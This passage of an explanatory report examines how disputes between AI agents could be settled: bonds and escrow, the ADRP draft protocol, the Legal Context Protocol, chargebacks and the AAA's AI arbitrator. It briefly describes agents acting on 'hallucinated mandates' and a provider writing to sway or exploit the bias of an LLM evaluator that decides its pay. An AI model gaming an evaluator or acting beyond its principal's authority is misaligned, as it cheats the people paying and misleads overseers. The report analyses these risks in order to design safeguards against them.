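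The cap on disputes per entry could protect bad entries as well as good ones. If the cap is three, the contributor of a false entry could get three friendly agents to file weak disputes. Honest agents could then no longer challenge the entry and would have to rely on the administrator. The friendly agents would lose some reputation, but that loss might be small compared with the benefit of keeping the false entry in place.

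Johnson tested parts of the design on 100 simulated agents, which were simple programs with fixed habits, such as approving everything, rather than language models. When 40% of the agents were honest, 82.6% of the entries that the full system accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under a simple majority vote. When only 25% were honest, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Hiding votes until everyone had voted made the largest difference. Without this step, the share of good entries fell by more than eight percentage points.

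These results support secret votes and giving more weight to voters with good records, but they don't show whether the limits on disputes work, because no simulated agent reached its limit. According to Johnson, no agent misbehaved often enough to trigger a sanction either, so turning sanctions off changed nothing. The paper contradicts this by also reporting that the system wrongly sanctioned 3.3% of honest and malfunctioning agents in the milder test. Johnson acknowledges that a proper test would need agents that try to harass others with repeated disputes.

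## Contracts between AI agents: arbitration clauses, protocols and the AI arbitrator

Removing an agent from a platform may stop it from doing more harm, but it doesn't return anybody's money. To get a refund, the shop in the catalogue dispute needs a contract that specifies in advance who will decide and how the loser will pay. Several proposals for such contracts appeared in 2026.

Suppose the shop's purchasing agent orders the German catalogue from the translation firm's agent for $100. The translation firm's agent also acts as a purchasing agent when it hires a third company's agent to convert the prices. The third company's agent gets a tenth of them wrong, the translation firm's agent passes the file on, and the shop asks for its money back.

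### Escrow and two bonds

Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a contract that would work as follows:

1. The shop pays the $100 into escrow, where a smart contract holds it.
2. The translation firm posts a bond before it starts work.
3. The firm delivers the catalogue. If the shop doesn't object within a fixed period, the firm gets the $100 and its bond.
4. To object, the shop posts a matching bond, and a program tries to settle the dispute.
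5. If the program can't, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the smart contract moves the money.

The proposal doesn't specify who receives a forfeited bond, which affects who will complain. Suppose filing costs the shop $5 and both bonds are $100. If the winner only gets its own bond back, the shop profits on average from complaining when its chance of winning is above 52.5%, as in the earlier example. If the winner also takes the loser's bond, that threshold falls to 35%.

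In the winner-takes-both version, a bond of B sets the threshold at (B + 5)/(100 + 2B), which stays below one half however large the bond is. A shop with a better than even chance of winning therefore always has a reason to complain. With the poor evidence from earlier, where true reports win 60% of the time and false ones 40%, any bond above $175 deters liars but not victims. But no bond deters a liar who expects to win more than half the time.

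To make disputes easier to settle, the proposal also has agents divide a job in advance into parts small enough for somebody to check. For the catalogue, that could mean checking the prices separately from the German text.

If the shop finds a mistake after the deadline, the firm keeps the money but its reputation score falls. This gives honest firms a reason to fix errors found late. But if late complaints don't require a bond, a competitor could file false ones to drive the firm out of the market, a threat the proposal lists.

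### When a subcontractor made the mistake

The shop has no contract with the company that converted the prices, so it claims against the translation firm. The firm can't avoid liability by blaming its subcontractor, but it can claim against the subcontractor in turn. Under the DeepMind proposal, the firm would also have checked the subcontractor's work and given the shop signed records of that check.

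Each extra link adds a dispute that a panel can get wrong. If panels uphold 90% of true claims and their errors are independent, the loss reaches the company at fault 81% of the time with two links and 59% with five. In the catalogue case, the firm has a 9% chance of having to pay the shop and then failing to recover the money.

Deadlines can cause the same problem. Suppose both contracts allow 72 hours after delivery for complaints. The subcontractor delivers at noon on Monday, the firm delivers at noon on Wednesday, and the shop complains on Friday. The shop is in time, but the firm's deadline for claiming against the subcontractor passed on Thursday. The firm needs a longer complaint period in its contract with the subcontractor than in its contract with the shop.

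In a long chain, the person who gave the original instruction can't be expected to check every company involved. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore suggests "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. If the translation firm accepts that liability, it in effect insures the shop, which only helps if the firm has enough money to pay claims.

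### A draft protocol for agents' disputes

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), short for Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, sets out more detailed rules. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Stone, who works for the company SwarmSync.AI, proposed it alone, and it has not been adopted as a standard. The April 2026 version was meant to become a standard, but the September version is only informational.

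ADRP starts from the fact that a signed log can prove what an agent did but not whether the principal wanted it. It divides disputes into two groups:

| A program decides | Arbitrators decide |
|---|---|
| Somebody altered the log or a signature is invalid | The work fails the contract's checks |
| The agent exceeded its written authority | The contract is vague or contradicts itself |
| The agent's authority had expired | The work arrived late |
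| Timestamps are out of order | The work meets the contract but is unfit for its purpose |
| Outside data contradict the log | |

The boundary between these groups is hard to draw. In April, Stone assigned disputes about whether an agent had exceeded its authority to the program in one place and to arbitrators in another. The September version also sends work that has failed an automatic check to arbitrators, even though a program has already found the failure. The shop and the translation firm could agree on a function that compares every price and still need a panel when it found errors.

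Automatic checks are useful only if the parties write them into the contract. Stone reports two estimates, 35% to 45% and 25%, of the chance that a typical contract would have adequate checks. Both are guesses from a brainstorming panel of software agents that helped develop the design. The draft calls for a 90-day trial alongside real transactions before anyone relies on the protocol.

### Fees, deadlines and standing

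ADRP has three tiers. The lowest is for transactions that settle immediately, and it allows no disputes. The rules for the other two are:

| | Up to $1,000 | Above $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complain | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Filing fee | 10%, from $1 to $100 | 10%, from $50 to $1,000 |
| Arbitrators | AI panel | Human panel |
| Time to rule | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |

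The shop would put down a $10 deposit to complain about its $100 catalogue. It would get the deposit back if it won, lose half if it lost after presenting new evidence, and lose it all if the complaint was frivolous. The losing side also pays the arbitrators 2%, or $2, so a failed complaint costs the shop at most $12. Ignoring the effort of filing, complaining pays whenever the chance of winning is above 11%.

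This fee would discourage spam but not most false reports. With the good evidence from the earlier example, deterring liars required a penalty of more than $18.75. The draft also suggests limiting each principal's complaints to 0.5% of its transactions in the past 30 days. Read literally, this limit would stop a shop with fewer than 200 transactions in that period from complaining at all.

Standing is the right to bring a case, and in ADRP only principals have it. An agent can flag a problem, but in the middle tier the flag expires after 72 hours unless the agent's principal acts. The rule keeps programs from becoming parties to lawsuits, but it means somebody has to read the flags. If this takes a $40-an-hour employee 15 minutes, the review costs $10, as much as the refund on a $10 purchase. Silence counts as approval, so sellers would usually keep the money for small jobs done badly.

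Stone's own example shows how a ruling could reward carelessness. A business tells its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland but doesn't name the state. The agent books one in Maine, but the business wanted Oregon. The panel returns $175 to the business and gives the hotel $75. The hotel supplied the room the agent booked, yet it bears most of the cost of a mistake on the buyer's side. Buyers would have less reason to write clear instructions if they could expect to recover 70% of the price. Both sides also have a reason to exaggerate, because the panel can choose any split. Baseball's final-offer rule would limit that exaggeration.

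The September version fixes a more obvious flaw. Stone's April version refunded the buyer automatically if the arbitrators missed their deadline, so a dishonest buyer could have won by overloading them with cases. The revised text recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing another panel, but its table of rules still lists a refund to the buyer.

### What makes an award enforceable

A smart contract can return the shop's $100 without a court. If the wrong prices also cost the shop $5,000 in sales, an arbitrator might award that amount, but the escrow holds only the payment and the bonds. If the translation firm won't pay the rest, the shop has to ask a court to enforce the award.

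American courts enforce arbitration awards under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, but generally only against a party that agreed to arbitrate. The law already allows programs to form contracts. The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, points out in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* that the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers contracts between electronic agents even if no person reviewed the terms.

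The agent still needs authority to agree. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $400. A purchase within those limits binds the principal. The law firm noted that courts had not yet applied these rules to autonomous AI systems. Reid and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a buyer's agent made a deal above a limit that its principal had just lowered. The seller would have to argue that the buyer's own conduct had made the agent's authority look genuine.

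It is also unclear whether permission to buy a translation includes permission to give up the right to go to court. ADRP deals with this by having the principal sign an arbitration agreement before the agent starts work. In April, Stone claimed that this agreement made the protocol enforceable without any change in the law. The September version says only that enforceability depends on the facts and the jurisdiction, and forbids presenting compliance with ADRP as a guarantee.

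A party also needs notice, meaning a fair chance to learn the terms. And the winner needs a person or company to sue, since a program has no assets. If the shop knows the seller only as an address on a blockchain, it can collect a $5,000 award only from the money in escrow.

### A fingerprint of the terms

The Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger launched in June 2026, mainly provides notice and proof of the terms. The seller publishes its terms along with a hash of them. Before paying, the buyer's agent reads the terms and checks that they match the hash. The hash then goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree about what the terms were, anyone can hash both copies and see which one matches the recorded hash.

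This is strong evidence. In the catalogue dispute, it could prove that the contract required every price to match the original and sent disputes to a particular arbitrator. It couldn't prove which file the translation firm delivered, or that the shop had authorised its agent to accept the terms. The association acknowledges that the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable.

The protocol lets parties choose any arbitrator, so they could name one available through Internet Court. The association has a commercial interest in arbitration clauses, although it says control of the protocol should eventually pass to a neutral foundation. Google, IBM and the online retailer Wayfair are among the founding contributors, but their support doesn't show how many transactions use the protocol.

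A small dispute may not be worth pursuing even with a perfect record of the terms. An early draft of the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* specification suggests having trusted software check deliveries before payment when deals are too small and numerous for later disputes to make sense. In the catalogue example, comparing the prices before releasing the $100 would have caught the errors without a panel.

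### When the buyer pays by card

Cardholders can already dispute a purchase through a chargeback. They complain to their bank, which can reverse the payment, and the merchant can respond with evidence. Cardholders don't need an arbitration clause and usually don't risk a bond, so under the reporting condition even weak complaints may be worth making, which is a familiar problem for merchants.

Cardholders often complain that they never authorised a purchase. A merchant can answer with evidence that the cardholder paid, such as a security code sent to the cardholder's phone. That defence assumes a person made the purchase. If an agent did, its owner may truthfully say, "I didn't buy this," even though the agent acted within its instructions.

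Davis Wright Tremaine expects that merchants without accepted proof of an agent's authority will rely on their existing fraud controls, which may block agents altogether. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* predicts that the first major conflicts will concern mistaken purchases, unexpected renewals and wrong products, and that each company will try to pass the loss to another. If card networks decide that these disputes are too hard to handle fairly, their rules could shape the market before courts do.

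If the shop paid the translation firm by card, a signed record of the agent's instructions could help the firm, as the merchant, defeat a false claim that the shop never authorised the order. But the record wouldn't show whether the prices were right.

### A model's draft and a human's signature

The American Arbitration Association also offers an AI arbitrator, although it doesn't yet handle cases like the catalogue dispute. The service opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes without live testimony, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Both sides must choose to use it.

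National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the procedure. The parties upload their claims and evidence, and the association assigns a human arbitrator, to whom either side can object. The model summarises the case, and the parties correct the summary. After the arbitrator approves the structure of the analysis, the model drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award. The association trained the model on more than 1,500 construction awards.

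The claimed savings vary. National Law Review reports that in early testing, costs fell by about 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25%. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) gives the association's estimate that a case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That is a reduction of 50% at the short end of the ranges and 40% at the long end, about twice the time saving reported from early testing.

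Neither estimate comes from a record of completed cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had issued no awards as of March 2026. Nobody appears to have published figures since then on its caseload, its errors or court challenges to its awards. Both sides must agree to use the service, which may keep its caseload low, because a party that owes money often benefits from delay.

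Accuracy matters because an arbitration award is hard to overturn. Courts can set one aside if the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded their powers, but they generally can't review the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor interviewed by Bloomberg Government, doubted that an invented citation would be enough by itself to overturn an award.

The human signature is meant to protect against such errors, and it also makes the award easier to enforce. Another law professor, Amy Schmitz, told Bloomberg that an award might not be enforceable if no human had approved it. This is a risk for ADRP's AI panels, at least when the winner is owed more than the escrow holds. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing side accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case, but a federal court in California dismissed the challenge for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the accusation.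 California's Senate passed a bill in January 2026 to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

A human arbitrator's signature is a weak safeguard if the arbitrator usually accepts the model's draft. The association could test this by giving the same completed cases to two groups of arbitrators, one with the model's draft and one without. Planting errors in some drafts would show how many the arbitrators catch.

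In March 2026 the association introduced the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction of how a dispute would end. Realistic predictions could help parties settle. But if the simulator reasons much like the AI arbitrator, a party could try different versions of its arguments until one produced a favourable prediction.

### Missing logs and unclear authority

All these procedures depend on records, which the American Arbitration Association warns may be partial or missing when agents trade at scale. A company may also want to withhold them. The translation firm, for example, might not want the shop to know who its subcontractor is, because the shop could then hire the subcontractor directly.

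An arbitrator can respond by ruling against a party that fails to produce a log it promised to keep. As in Shin's model of arbitration, a party's silence is informative when that party should have the evidence. But honest companies also lose records. Suppose that in 100 disputes, 20 sellers are at fault and all of them hide their logs, while 5% of the 80 innocent sellers, or four, have lost theirs. Ruling against all 24 sellers without logs would be right five times out of six.

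Authority can be unclear even when the records are complete. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* explains that contract law developed around recognisable human acts, such as reading a page and clicking a button, which agents spread over time and across several systems. It may be hard to identify when the principal agreed.

A signed instruction doesn't fully solve this, because a confused or compromised program might have written it. Stone calls such an instruction a "hallucinated mandate" and acknowledges the problem is unsolved for transactions in the lower two tiers. Asking the principal to confirm each purchase would help at first, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without much thought.

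### One model as judge and paymaster

A marketplace could save money by having one language model read both sides' messages, decide whether the work succeeded, explain the decision and release the payment. The seller would then have a strong reason to write for the model instead of doing the job well. *Beyond Self-Resolution*, from July 2026, proposes separating these tasks for paid advice, such as a provider's plan for moving a company's software to a new system:

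1. A program turns each provider's report into a standard record of its claims and evidence.
2. The marketplace uses all the records to choose a provider and a plan.
3. A separate evaluation decides how well the advice turned out, without using the paid provider's own report.
4. The written explanation follows from the recorded decision and can't change the payment.

Calling a second model to evaluate the provider's work is not enough to make the evaluation impartial. If the evaluator sees the provider's report or its summary, the provider can still influence its own pay. Language models also tend to favour text that they recognise as their own, so an evaluator may favour a provider that uses the same model.

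The paper calculates how much influence of this kind the payments can tolerate. Let m be the extra amount that honest advice earns on average under a clean evaluation, and D the most that a provider could gain outside the payment by swaying the decision. Let L be the difference between the highest and lowest payment. Finally, let ε be the leakage, the most by which the probability of any evaluation result can differ from what it would be under a clean evaluation. Honesty remains the best choice if

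m > D + 2Lε.

The 2 is there because a provider can gain both by manipulating the evaluator and by catering to a bias the evaluator already has.

For example, suppose payments range from $0 to $100, honest advice earns $30 more, and swaying the decision is worth $5 to the provider. With a leakage of 0.10, the right-hand side is $25, so honest advice is more profitable. With a leakage of 0.15, it is $35, so the guarantee fails. Doubling every payment raises the two sides to $60 and $65, so the guarantee still fails. Larger payments can outweigh a provider's outside interests, but they proportionally increase the profit from exploiting a biased evaluator.

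Random audits help. If the marketplace settles a third of cases using a clean evaluation, the leakage falls from 0.15 to 0.10 and honest reporting is again the better strategy. The marketplace's checks on its inspectors in the earlier example worked in a similar way.

The same concern applies to arbitrators' pay. In ADRP, the panel in a $100 dispute earns $2 whoever wins. But Stone also allows forfeited filing fees to fund the pool of arbitrators, so ruling the shop's complaint frivolous would add $10 to the pool. Using those fees for something else would remove this incentive to rule complaints frivolous.

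*Beyond Self-Resolution* can't be applied to arbitration unchanged, because an arbitrator has to hear the accused. In the catalogue dispute, the translation firm's agent could tell the panel where to look, while the refund depended on the delivered file and the original prices. This approach works if the firm claims that every price was correct, but if it argues that the contract allowed it to round prices, the panel has to consider the argument itself.
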